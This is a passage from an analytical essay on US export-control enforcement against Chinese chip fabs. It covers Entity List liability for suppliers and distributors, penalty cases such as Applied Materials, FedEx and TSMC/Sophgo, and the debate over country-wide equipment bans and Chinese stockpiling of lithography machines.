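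The letters didn't bind suppliers that hadn't received one, but the news that US officials suspected the two fabs gave those suppliers a reason to make further inquiries. A supplier selling 3B991 tools needed a licence under section 744.23 if it was unsure how advanced the fabs were.

A letter can still leave some doubt. The one Applied Materials received about SMIC identified the customer but didn't settle whether equipment finished in South Korea still counted as American.

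### When the customer can't or won't answer

Exporters argue that BIS expects them to verify things that nobody outside China can reliably verify. A fab's ownership can be hard to trace, and its managers decide which production lines a visitor sees. A supplier that inspects a machine on the day it is installed may not know where it will be a year later.

Chinese law makes this harder. In January 2021, China's commerce ministry issued blocking rules that let it order companies not to comply with certain foreign laws that restrict their trade with other countries. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law followed that June. It forbids people and organisations from carrying out, or helping to carry out, discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese companies, and a Chinese company that loses business as a result can sue. The Data Security Law, which took effect that September, bars companies from giving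 data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval.

None of these laws clearly forbids a distributor from telling an American supplier who its customer is. But the distributor may reasonably worry that the supplier will use the name to refuse a sale or pass it to BIS. Fisher-Owens, who thinks it has become harder to get end users' names from distributors, told Kharon that the blocking law was now much more prominent. US law may also require an American toolmaker's Chinese subsidiary to stop supplying a customer, which could then sue the subsidiary in China.

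The data restrictions may also affect investigations. Cadence gave US officials communications and transaction records that it had collected outside China. The plea agreement doesn't explain why the records came from outside the country, but the Data Security Law is a likely reason.

BIS's guidance answers the exporters' complaint simply, by saying that a seller with unresolved concerns should not ship. The first red flag on its list is a customer reluctant to discuss the end use. Chinese law may really be why the customer is silent, but the seller still doesn't know where the goods are going. The seller can apply for a licence and let BIS decide. If the suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends, Red Flag 29 would apply the same approach to unknown ownership percentages.

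This answer is hard on honest customers and their suppliers. Licence decisions can be slow, and a fab that needs a machine may buy it from a Japanese company instead. Treating every gap in a seller's information as a red flag would also be hard for BIS to reconcile with its own advice that sellers can normally rely on what customers tell them.

The exporters' case is much weaker for large machines than for small parts. A toolmaker usually knows where its engineers installed an etching machine, which parts the fab keeps ordering and what the fab needs help with. If the fab suddenly refuses service visits or won't say where the machine is, the toolmaker has good reason to stop supplying it. The maker of a $500 flowmeter sold from a distributor's stock may never learn the customer's name, and if nothing about the distributor's order looks unusual, the guidance doesn't require the maker to ask.

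## When is the exporter liable, and when the intermediary or the buyer?

A company that ships American goods to a listed fab without a required licence breaks US law, even if it made an honest mistake. Companies that helped with the shipment and the fab that bought the goods can also be liable. But BIS has collected its penalties in these cases almost entirely from American and European sellers and contractors, because it has few ways to make a Chinese fab pay.

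The Ohio manufacturer from the earlier examples sells $200,000 worth of American-made EAR99 seals to a distributor in Singapore, which delivers them to West, the Chinese fab on the Entity List for all items subject to the EAR. Nobody applied for a licence, which the seals needed for West but not for Singapore.

### What BIS must prove

BIS brings charges under section 764.2 of the EAR. The table lists the violations in BIS's *Part 764* that matter most for this sale and the state of mind each requires in a civil case.

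| Violation | What BIS must prove | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited conduct | The company did something the EAR forbid, such as shipping without a required licence | None, unless the licence requirement itself depends on knowledge |
| Causing or aiding | Someone did a forbidden act, and the company caused, helped, procured, permitted or approved it | None |
| Solicitation or attempt | The company asked someone to commit a violation, or tried to commit one | An intention to make the shipment, but apparently no awareness that it was illegal |
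| Conspiracy | The company acted with someone else to bring about a forbidden act | A shared plan |
| Acting with knowledge | The company bought, sold, stored, moved, financed, used or serviced an item connected with a violation | Knowledge of the violation |
| False statements | The company misled US officials, or hid an important fact from them, in an investigation, an export document or a transaction | None stated |
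| Evasion | The company took part in a transaction or did anything else to get round the rules | Intent to evade |

The entry on attempts is based on the Applied Materials case, in which BIS charged the company with two attempted shipments while accepting that it had misunderstood the law.

A distributor misleads the US government, even without contacting it, if it falsely tells the manufacturer that the seals are for a fab in Malaysia and the manufacturer repeats this in its export filing. Statements also stay in effect after the goods have left, so a distributor that honestly named the Malaysian fab and then decided to sell to West would have to notify BIS immediately.

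BIS can bring several charges over one shipment. It charged Nordic Maritime, a Singapore company, with illegally reexporting seismic survey equipment to Iran, doing so knowingly, and misleading investigators. It also charged an individual, Morten Innhaug, with aiding the company.

### Why an honest mistake is no defence

Strict liability in civil export cases rests mainly on *Iran Air v. Kugelman*, a 1993 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington. In 1985, the airline had taken three American signal generators from Germany to Iran without US permission. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that Iran Air had violated the law "unwittingly", but the court agreed with the Commerce Department that a company could be liable for causing a violation it didn't know about.

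The courier company FedEx tried to stop BIS from applying the same standard to aiding a violation. BIS had accused it of 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts and other equipment to listed organisations in France and Pakistan. According to BIS, FedEx's software didn't flag a recipient, even at a listed address, unless its name exactly matched the full name on the Entity List. FedEx paid $500,000 to settle, then sued, arguing that nobody can aid a violation without knowing about it.

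In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), Judge Millett rejected the argument that civil liability for aiding a violation requires knowledge. Congress had required wilfulness for crimes, and knowledge or intent for some civil violations, but none of these for civil aiding. *Iran Air* had already upheld strict liability for "cause", which appears in the same sentence of the regulation as "aid". The court also gave BIS extra deference because the case concerned national security.

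The ruling is narrow. Congress has exempted BIS's export-control work from ordinary judicial review, so FedEx had to show that the agency had plainly exceeded its powers, a claim the court compared to a "Hail Mary pass". To reject that claim, the court had to find only that BIS's reading of the law wasn't blatantly wrong, not that it was the best reading.

Two years later the same court, the D.C. Circuit (2024), threw out a $1 million fine against Amazon under laws that restrict imports of plant and animal products. It held that civil aiding generally requires "conscious and culpable participation", and that storing and delivering goods for overseas sellers wasn't enough. A freight company accused of aiding the shipment to West would cite that decision but would probably still lose, because of the two rulings, only the FedEx one interprets the export statute.

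Strict liability is hard on a courier that delivers about 15 million packages a day. The best argument for it is that only the companies handling the goods can check their destination, and they would have less reason to do so if ignorance were a defence. BIS also considers fault when it sets the penalty. Its guidelines say that many apparent violations are isolated good-faith mistakes, and that it may close such cases with a warning letter or no action.

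GlobalFoundries received a $500,000 penalty for wafers it sent between February 2021 and October 2022 to SJ Semiconductor, an SMIC-related company on the US Entity List. One of GlobalFoundries' customers had chosen SJ Semiconductor to package and test its chips. GlobalFoundries knew that shipments to SJ Semiconductor needed a licence, but a data-entry error kept the name out of its screening system, so the system never checked these shipments.

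The maximum penalty was at least $34 million, twice the value of the wafers. BIS (2024) said it reduced the penalty significantly because the company disclosed the shipments, cooperated and fixed the problem. BIS also accepted that Applied's mistake was a misunderstanding, but Applied paid twice the value of its equipment.

Checking names correctly isn't always enough either, because the Entity List also includes some addresses. *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (Edwards, 2026) reports that an affiliate of Teledyne FLIR, an American maker of thermal cameras, exported cameras to a listed address eight times in 2024. Teledyne FLIR and its affiliates agreed to pay $1 million for these exports and other violations.

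If a company finds a significant old violation and deliberately decides not to disclose it, BIS treats that decision as an aggravating factor. Disclosure counts in the company's favour only if it comes before the government has learned of the matter and begun an inquiry, and it doesn't prevent a criminal prosecution.

### Criminal liability and maximum penalties

A criminal conviction requires wilfulness. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about unlicensed gun dealing, the Supreme Court held that wilfulness generally means knowing the conduct is unlawful. Prosecutors must also convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt, while BIS only has to show an administrative law judge that a violation is more likely than not.

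If the Ohio manufacturer's sales manager sees West's name on the order but has never heard of the Entity List, the company is liable to BIS, but the manager has probably committed no crime. But if a colleague has warned the manager that selling to West requires a licence, and the manager then asks the distributor to take West's name off the order, prosecutors have good evidence of wilfulness.

| Sanction | Maximum |
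|---|---|
| Civil penalty | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, for each violation |
| Criminal fine under the export statute | $1 million for each violation |
| Prison, for individuals | 20 years for each violation |
| Denial of export privileges after a conviction | 10 years from the conviction, under the U.S. Code |

The civil penalty figure is the one that applied to BIS's settlements in early 2026. The government normally adjusts it for inflation each January, and it was $364,992 in November 2024. Criminal fines can exceed $1 million because another federal law allows courts to impose up to twice the gain from a crime.

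The seals in the example cost $200,000, so the civil maximum is $400,000 per violation. If BIS charged the Singapore distributor with the same three types of violation as it did Nordic, the distributor could owe up to $1.2 million.

### Passing through Singapore or being sold there

If the manufacturer ships the seals to West and the vessel merely stops in Singapore, BIS counts the shipment as an export to China. It applies the same principle to reexports, so a distributor that sends the seals from Singapore to West through Vietnam has reexported them to China.

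If the distributor buys the seals for its own stock and West orders them months later, the manufacturer's export ends in Singapore. The distributor makes the reexport and is responsible for the licence. In explaining who is responsible when a hacker steals technology from a database, BIS (2016) wrote that an export "is not the cause of a third person's later reexport" of the same item. It added that the original exporter could still be liable if it had conspired with the thief.

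A sale is harder to classify when the distributor already has West's order, buys the seals to fill it, and sends them on. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) treated goods "intended for reexport" to a new country as exports to that country. BIS's 2016 revision omitted those words, so a genuine resale now fits the definition less clearly.

Which country counts as the destination makes little difference when the fab is listed. West is the end user of the seals, so the manufacturer's own shipment needs a licence either way. The destination matters more when a licence requirement depends on the country alone.

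In the Applied Materials case, BIS quoted the transit rule but charged the shipments from South Korea as reexports. It still held Applied, the American parent, liable because Applied had arranged both the shipments to South Korea and the onward shipments to China.

### Six versions of the same sale

In the first version, the distributor buys the seals for stock and the manufacturer has no reason to suspect that they will go to West. Each of the other versions changes one fact.

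| Version | Manufacturer | Distributor | West |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer knew nothing | Not liable, because its export to Singapore was lawful | Liable for an unlicensed reexport, even if it didn't know the rule | Liable in principle for causing the reexport, and for buying with knowledge if it knew there was no licence |
| The order named West | Liable for an unlicensed export to a listed end user, and possibly for acting with knowledge | Liable for the reexport, and for conspiracy if the two companies planned it together | As above |
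| The manufacturer ignored a red flag | Liable for acting with knowledge if the red flag made a sale to West highly probable | Liable for the reexport | As above |
| The distributor already had West's order but named a Malaysian fab | Technically liable, because West was the real end user | Liable for the reexport, acting with knowledge, evasion and probably a false statement | As above, and for conspiracy if it helped with the lie |
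| The distributor held the stock in Shanghai and delivered it there | Not liable, because its export to the distributor was lawful | Liable for an unlicensed in-country transfer | Liable in principle for causing the transfer, and for buying with knowledge |
| The seals were foreign-made and outside the EAR | Not liable, unless the US persons rule applies | Not liable | Not liable |

West may be liable even though it only placed an order. The ban on causing or aiding covers anyone who "procures" a forbidden act, and ordering the seals from the distributor arguably does that. The ban on acting with knowledge covers buying and using goods, and BIS's *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported or reexported* confirms that this ban applies to a "non-U.S. Third Party". West would have trouble claiming ignorance, because it knows it is listed and can ask the distributor for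 a copy of the licence. BIS does not appear to have tested either theory against a listed Chinese fab.

Without the red flag, the manufacturer would not be liable for a sale of general stock. If it knows that the distributor sells almost everything to West, BIS could reasonably infer that it has reason to know where its goods are going. US sanctions on Iran work similarly, though their test doesn't govern the Entity List. Under those sanctions, a seller may have reason to know where its goods are going if the foreign buyer deals "exclusively or predominantly" with Iran, according to the law firm Steptoe.

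The fourth version is the harshest for the manufacturer, which asked who the customer was, received a false answer and had no reason to doubt it, but still made an unlicensed export to a listed end user. If the manufacturer had made proper checks, BIS would probably take no action or send a warning letter. Prosecutors likewise did not publicly accuse the American seller in the GaStone case.

If a contractor had arranged the delivery in Shanghai, BIS could also charge the contractor with causing or aiding it, as it did with Exyte.

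The last version depends on the seals never entering the United States, because foreign-made goods are subject to the EAR while they are in the country. Alpha and Omega Semiconductor, a California company, exported foreign-designed, foreign-made electronics from the United States to Huawei. It agreed to pay $4.25 million for 15 violations, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Settles With Semiconductor Developer Over Exports of Foreign-Produced Electronics* (2025).

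The Ohio company would need a licence under the US persons rule, even for entirely foreign seals, if it authorised the shipment knowing the seals were for making advanced chips at West.

### TSMC and its customer Sophgo

TSMC, the world's biggest contract chipmaker, may have been deceived in a similar way. In autumn 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC. Reuters' sources said the chip matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company (The Japan Times, 2025). TechSpot reported that Huawei allegedly gave its designs to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

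TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo after the discovery. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping to China any chips at 7 nanometres or below that could be used for AI, according to Claims Journal (2025). BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List two months later.

In April 2025, Reuters' sources said that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. If BIS set the penalty at twice the value of the sales, $1 billion would imply sales of about $500 million. As of December 2026, neither BIS nor TSMC appears to have announced a charge, a settlement or an end to the investigation.

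How much the alleged deception would help TSMC depends on why its chips were subject to the EAR. The Huawei version of the foreign direct product rule depends on the seller's knowledge, so a convincing lie could be a complete defence. Another version, for powerful AI chips, depends on what the chip can do and where it is going. Deception would probably help TSMC less under that version, because it knew it was supplying a Chinese company and had the design in its own factory.

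Under BIS's November 2026 chip rule, chipmakers can no longer rely on a customer's specifications to judge a design's performance, according to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026). The rule affects even 16- and 14-nanometre chips, a technology about ten years old, and Chinese designers must now prove that their chips comply. These requirements did not apply when TSMC made the chips for Sophgo.

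### Why foreign buyers are hard to punish

BIS can start a civil case against West by mailing a charging letter to its last known address. If West doesn't answer within 30 days, the judge can treat the allegations as true. West could then ignore the penalty, because a Chinese court is very unlikely to collect it for the US government. Unless West has assets or business in the United States, BIS would get little more than a public finding.

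Criminal cases face a similar problem. Since 2016, federal rules have made it easier to serve a summons on a company abroad, but prosecutors still can't make its managers attend a trial. The United States has no extradition treaty with China. Other countries usually extradite people only for conduct that is also a crime under their own law, and selling ordinary seals to a Chinese fab may be legal in those countries.

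Individuals are more exposed to arrest when they travel. Alex Tsai, who was believed to live in Taiwan, was arrested in Estonia and extradited to the United States (Department of Justice, 2014). Prosecutors accused him of evading sanctions imposed over weapons proliferation, so an Estonian court may have found extradition easier to approve than in a case about chipmaking parts. In the GaStone case, officers could arrest Lin Chen because she was in the United States.

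US authorities can reach a distributor in Singapore more easily than a fab in China. In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials inspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company that BIS suspected of export violations involving AI chips, and interviewed its chief executive. The criminal investigation was continuing that November, according to the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). BIS also denied Nordic's export privileges for 15 years but sent the fine back to the judge for reconsideration.

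Such a denial can hurt a foreign company even if BIS never collects any money. The company may not take part in transactions involving exported items that are subject to the EAR, and other companies may not supply it with such items or use them to service its machines. BIS can extend the order to related companies. These standard terms appear in the BIS order under which Applied could face the same sanction.

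This threat worked against ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had illegally shipped American goods to Iran. ZTE agreed in 2017 to pay up to $1.19 billion in a settlement with several US agencies. In April 2018 BIS activated a suspended denial order because ZTE had lied about disciplining its staff. The company stopped its main operations within weeks, since it depended on American chips. It then agreed to pay another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow to have the order lifted. (BIS seems to leave ZTE out when it ranks Applied's penalty as its second-highest.)

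Foreign companies that still want American goods have a similar reason to settle. Exyte, for example, settled with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which made payment a condition of any future export licence. In the settlement, Exyte accepted that BIS had jurisdiction over it and gave up the chance to have an American court decide whether BIS could regulate deliveries between Chinese addresses.

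BIS can list a company instead of penalising it, which is quicker because BIS doesn't have to prove a violation. A listing is also difficult to challenge. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that BIS had listed over alleged forced labour, sued, but the appeals court refused to suspend the listing while the case continued (Justia, *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, 2022).

But BIS has already listed West, so it can't use listing as a threat. A denial order would go further, since it could also cut off licensed shipments. BIS doesn't appear to have issued one against SMIC, perhaps because American toolmakers would lose those sales.

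### Who has paid

| Sale | Known sanction on the seller | Known sanction on the intermediary or arranger |
|---|---|---|
| Seagate's hard drives to Huawei | $300 million | None involved |
| Applied's ion implanters to SMIC | $252.5 million | None on the South Korean contractor |
| Bosch's sensors and software to Huawei | $36.2 million | None known |
| Alpha and Omega's electronics to Huawei | $4.25 million | None known |
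| Coastal's brushes to SMIC | $1.7 million, all suspended | None known on the two distributors |
| Flowmeters and other parts to SMIC Beijing | None known on the Chinese suppliers | $1.5 million for Exyte |
| Dynatex's wafer-cutting machine to GaStone | No accusation | Lin Chen pleaded guilty |
| Equipment allegedly acquired for SMIC in Beijing | Sellers not identified | BIS listed GMC and Jicun |
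| TSMC's chips, allegedly for Huawei | Investigation with no known outcome | BIS listed Sophgo |

None of the Chinese buyers in the table appears to have paid a penalty over these sales. American sellers account for about $558 million of the total. Two German companies account for nearly all the rest, and both have substantial business that depends on access to American goods. A company can accumulate several years of violations before it has to pay, as Bosch did by selling to Huawei from 2020 to 2024 (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*).

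BIS occasionally penalizes foreign buyers. In 2002 Realtek, a Taiwanese chip company, settled allegations that it had bought American air-conditioning equipment while under a denial order. BIS imposed a $44,000 penalty and denied the company's export privileges for another two years.

The pattern reflects where BIS has leverage, which isn't always over the company most at fault. BIS penalised Coastal and Exyte, which had misunderstood the rules, but only listed GMC and Jicun, which it accuses of illegally acquiring equipment for SMIC. Penalising sellers can still protect the controls, because a fab can't replace an American toolmaker as easily as it can replace a distributor. It works less well for cheap parts, which a new distributor can buy from stock under a name BIS doesn't know.

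## Would controls on all of China work better than controls on named companies?

Country-wide controls would probably work better for large machines, which only a few companies make, provided that Japan and the Netherlands adopted them too. They would be much less effective for valves, meters and other ordinary parts. Congress is close to passing a bill that moves toward such controls, but Chinese chipmakers have already bought years' worth of some foreign machines.

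The United States now uses both kinds of control. The House Select Committee on the CCP counts more than three dozen kinds of high-end tool that need a licence for any fab in China. The debate is about the many other tools that can make either older or advanced chips, which BIS restricts mainly for listed companies and for fabs that make, or might make, advanced chips.

### Why a list falls behind

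PXW's sister companies stayed off the Entity List for two years after BIS listed PXW, so they could keep buying. According to the committee's October 2025 report, two of the three American toolmakers together earned 20 percent of their 2024 worldwide revenue from Chinese companies that were under US restrictions by February 2025. Only 2 percent of worldwide revenue came from companies already restricted at the time of sale, so about nine-tenths of the sales to these Chinese companies were made before the restrictions applied.

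The other argument for country-wide controls is that a machine can move once it is in China. Under a list of named companies, a seller has to find out who owns the customer, what the customer makes and whether the machine will still be there next year. If BIS restricted the machine for all of China, the seller would only have to know that the machine was going to China.

ASML's sales allow a rough comparison of the two methods. In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted exports to China of the company's three best immersion machines, which print circuits with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a film of water. By 2024 Chinese orders for two of them, the NXT:2100i and NXT:2050i, had dropped to zero. An older model, the NXT:1980i, needed a US licence only for certain advanced fabs, and Chinese orders for it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024.

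The committee says buyers ordered the older model purportedly for fabs making less advanced chips, although it can also produce 7-nanometre ones. This is good evidence that a country-wide rule stops sales and that buyers switch to equipment it doesn't cover. It isn't evidence of diversion, because the NXT:1980i also suits a 28-nanometre fab.

Controls on all of China could still be weak if BIS approved many licences under them. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker filed 196 licence applications for SMIC or its restricted affiliates, of which BIS approved 110 and denied 22. Another filed 66, of which BIS approved 39 and denied five. Most of the rest were pending or had been returned without a decision. SMIC got much of its equipment because BIS allowed it, so the committee wants a presumption of denial as well as wider coverage.

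### What the sales figures prove

Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five big toolmakers in 2024, which was 39 percent of the toolmakers' worldwide revenue. Sales to companies under restrictions at the time were much smaller, and most came from outside the United States.

| Seller | Sales in 2024 to companies restricted at the time | Change since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research together | $786 million | Down 56 percent |
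| Tokyo Electron | $1.23 billion | More than tripled, together with ASML |
| ASML | $2.98 billion | More than tripled, together with Tokyo Electron |

The committee concludes that the lists restrained American companies while foreign ones kept selling. That is probably right, but the figures don't show that foreign companies took $4.2 billion of business from American ones. Most of that sum went to ASML, which has no American competitor in its main business, lithography. Tokyo Electron does compete directly with American companies, so its $1.23 billion is more relevant, though that includes sales to customers it would have had anyway.

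The data has other limits. The companies' fiscal years don't match. The committee converted euros and yen at one fixed rate for all years and assumed the companies' own figures were accurate. The $38 billion covers services as well as machines, and it seems to count sales to every chip factory in China, including those owned by South Korean companies. As with the Lam figures, "restricted" covers more companies than the Entity List does, so some of these sales needed no export licence. Early figures for 2025 suggested that ASML and Tokyo Electron were selling less to restricted companies than in 2024, though the committee couldn't tell whether this would last.

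### What the committee would change

The committee made nine recommendations. The table lists the ones most directly related to how equipment and parts reach restricted fabs, with an assessment in the last column of what each would miss.

| Proposal | Gap it would close | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Country-wide ban on a much wider range of tools | New companies, sister companies and transfers between fabs | Machines smuggled through other countries |
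| Controls on important components of chipmaking tools | EAR99 and foreign-made parts that help Chinese toolmakers replace American machines | Parts with many makers and many uses |
| Sales only to final users, with routine inspections | Distributors' stock and shared warehouses | Transfers between inspections |
| Notices to BIS about shipments | BIS's ignorance of sales that need no licence | Sales with a false user on the notice |
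| Location tracking | Machines that someone moves to another fab | Wafers that someone carries to a machine that stays put |
| Alignment with allies | Japanese and Dutch sales and servicing | Chinese suppliers |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | Violations that only insiders can see | Cases where insiders are too frightened to report |

The proposed ban would cover every tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the largest size in use. Fabs widely use these wafers for chips of around 90 nanometres and below, so the ban would affect far more than advanced chips. The committee chose wafer size because it is very hard to design around, whereas a toolmaker can adjust a machine to fall just outside a technical limit. BIS would grant licences only where a Chinese company already made a comparable tool in substantial quantity.

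The committee would add the tools in ECCNs 3B993 and 3B994, which BIS already treats as important to advanced fabs. If allies refused to join, BIS would use the foreign direct product rule, on the basis that almost every complex tool contains a chip.

Component controls are meant to restrict Chinese toolmakers. Section 744.23 already restricts exports of listed items to them, but it doesn't cover EAR99 parts, which are not on the control list. Toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other companies, and even ASML depends on a single German supplier, Carl Zeiss SMT, for its optics. The committee wants BIS to ask the industry which components matter, accept confidential answers and update its list of those components every year.

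There is some evidence that components are a constraint. Chinese toolmakers had record orders stretching into 2027, but trouble getting components could delay the revenue, according to *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* (Li, 2026). But controls would help only where the missing parts come from the United States or from countries that cooperate with it.

The shipment notices would copy those BIS already requires under its licence exception for some listed fabs. They would work well with tracking, because BIS would have reason to investigate if a machine that belonged in a Wuxi fab was tracked to Shenzhen. Neither would help with SMIC's wafer bridge, since the machine never leaves the building.

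Whistleblowers might reveal whose wafers a machine is processing, since a fab's staff know this. The Cadence case shows how much a seller's own employees can also know for years before anyone tells the authorities. The committee hopes to attract informants inside China too, but they would take a serious personal risk, so the scheme would probably produce more tips from distributors and toolmakers' staff elsewhere.

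### The case against a wider ban

Toolmakers pay for research out of sales. If a company that spends 15 percent of its revenue on research lost $5 billion in Chinese sales, it would have $750 million less for research, unless it found other customers or spent a larger share of its revenue. If Chinese competitors picked up those sales, they would have more to spend on their own research.

Supporters reply that the demand will move elsewhere. The committee quotes ASML's former chief executive, Peter Wennink, who expected a "temporary hiccup" if China were shut out of all growth, because somebody would build the fabs in another country. The market in 2026 supports this so far. China's share of ASML's revenue fell from 41 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (2026), but TrendForce's *Geopolitics & Lithography*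 (2026) describes the company's orders as secure because demand is high. However, the industry is in a boom, with equipment scarce around the world, and losing the Chinese market would hurt much more in a slump.

The objection about foreign suppliers applies to company lists as much as to country-wide bans, since Tokyo Electron can sell to a listed fab as easily as to an unlisted one. It is an argument for getting allies to agree first, which has been hard. In April 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the committee, told Secretary of State Marco Rubio that ASML planned to begin shipping some DUV machines to China as soon as autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026). The committee suggests offering allies lower tariffs and joint investment before asserting US jurisdiction over their machines.

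During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, with discouraging results. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds that CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. It also finds that such control lists grow over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, sees the same growth in the current controls, which began with a narrow set of technologies and now cover large parts of the chip industry. A ban on every 300-millimetre tool would be another large expansion.

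China can also retaliate. More than 5 percent of the equipment and materials that US chipmakers receive come from China, which also has about 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires (Ruberry 2026, *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*). In July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan to put three export-control measures into the US defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Its brief controls on rare earths in 2025 suggest that it is willing to retaliate.

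The case for a country-wide ban is weakest for parts. Thousands of companies make valves, meters and seals, and most of their Chinese customers have nothing to do with chips. BIS would have to either license a huge volume of ordinary trade or restrict parts only for fabs, in which case it would again have to find out who each customer is. The flowmeters in the Exyte case and the brushes in the Coastal case already needed a licence, but nobody applied for one, and a broader rule would not by itself have changed that.

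Even for machines, a country-wide rule would shift evasion from transfers within China to smuggling across its border. The US already restricts advanced AI chips for all companies headquartered in China, and prosecutors still regularly bring smuggling cases. Etching machines are much harder to hide than chips, so a ban on them should be easier to enforce, but a determined buyer could still order one through a company in Malaysia.

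### Do controls speed up Chinese substitution?

Chinese toolmakers are gaining ground. They had 6 percent of their home market in 2020 and 14 percent in 2023, according to figures the committee cites. *중 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), using data from a Chinese research firm, reports that by September 2026 they accounted for about 23 percent of spending on new equipment and 35 percent of installed equipment. The two sets of figures come from different sources and may not be strictly comparable. The Korean report attributes the increase to American controls and, more recently, to the worldwide shortage of equipment.

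China's progress in making its own chipmaking tools varies widely by type of machine. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Tavenner, 2026), an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, finds the biggest gains in ion implanters and in tools for deposition, etching and cleaning. Lithography remains one of the weakest areas. Applied Materials broke the law to keep SMIC's business, selling it ion implanters through South Korea, but some of that business may be going to Chinese competitors anyway.

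Tavenner also finds that Chinese companies lost market share in every major category of tool for assembling, testing and packaging chips. American controls have mostly not covered those tools. That fits the theory that controls push Chinese fabs towards local suppliers, although one year of data is limited evidence. Lithography doesn't fit the theory well, because its controls are among the tightest and China has made the least progress there, presumably because the machines are so difficult to build.

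Buyers also respond to the possibility of future controls. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese companies are switching to locally made older-generation chips partly as a hedge against future restrictions, but also because of government pressure and because the local chips have become more competitive. China now has about half of the world's capacity for these chips.

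The committee doesn't accept that controls do much to make China replace foreign tools with its own. In 2015, years before the main controls, China announced its plan to replace foreign tools, and its national chip fund has raised about $100 billion in three rounds since 2014. The committee doubts that Chinese toolmakers could make good use of more money. It argues that partial controls are the worst option because they let Chinese companies copy one machine at a time while foreign machines keep the rest of the production line running, whereas a complete ban would force them to replace everything at once.

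This argument is plausible for the next few years. *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) reports that YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory, is aiming for 70 percent domestic tools but still depends on foreign ones for its advanced chips. A fab that can replace 70 percent of its tools still can't run without the other 30 percent. The argument is weaker over a longer period, because a complete ban would remove foreign competition for the 77 percent of new spending that Chinese toolmakers don't yet have and would force their customers to help them improve.

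Wessner's CSIS study *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026) concludes that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership, and recommends targeted limits together with investment at home. Many supporters of a ban could agree with that conclusion and still want the delay. The disagreement is partly about how much a few years' delay matters. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, treats the prospect of AI systems improving themselves as central to the debate over US technology controls. If that prospect makes the next few years decisive, slowing Chinese chipmaking now could be worth it even if China's tool industry ends up stronger in the 2030s. Otherwise, the case for slowing it looks much weaker.

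### What stockpiles change

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that two Chinese memory-chip makers, CXMT and YMTC, had bought enough DUV lithography machines to cover three years of expansion. ASML made the machines, according to *中國國產DUV還沒問世！兩大廠商驚曝囤積ASML曝光機三年用量* (2026), an account of that report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

The national stock is larger. *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) describes a report that counts 343 immersion machines in China, including 270 from ASML that can make 7-nanometre processors. That doesn't mean that all 270 are in advanced fabs.

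China has used such a stock before. Its well-known 7-nanometre chips came from DUV machines bought from ASML before the restrictions, according to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts*. In *The Lithography Loophole*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) expect the existing machines to print millions of high-end processor dies (the pieces of silicon inside finished chips) in 2026. They want urgent limits on buying and upgrading older lithography machines.

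If these reports are right, a ban on new lithography machines would have little effect on CXMT and YMTC before about 2029. A ban that also covered other tools could have an effect sooner, because a fab with a three-year supply of lithography machines can't keep expanding if it runs out of etching or measuring tools after one year. The reports cover only lithography, so they don't show whether CXMT and YMTC have similar stocks of other tools.

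Stockpiles also make upkeep more important. Stored machines will need service engineers, spare parts and software once they are running. Chinese fabs can stockpile some parts, but seals and chemicals don't keep forever, and fabs will still need engineers to help with new faults. Restrictions on parts and foreign servicing could therefore reduce the value of machines that China already owns, which a sales ban can't do.

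The committee wants BIS to take the aggressive step of issuing guidance that advanced Chinese fabs have probably acquired some equipment illegally. Anyone servicing equipment there would then need a licence under the ban on acting with knowledge of a violation. BIS could do this without new legislation. But the ban applies to particular items connected with a violation, and a Dutch company could reasonably object that BIS hadn't shown such a connection for the machine it was repairing.

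Long public debates make the problem worse because buyers who know a control is coming can order before it starts. The grace period that the MATCH Act would give allied governments would also give Chinese fabs more time to order.

### What is law in December 2026?

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) is the main pending bill on chipmaking equipment. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®– UV’s Geopolitical Horizons* suggested that it might end up "quietly buried", but that now looks unlikely.

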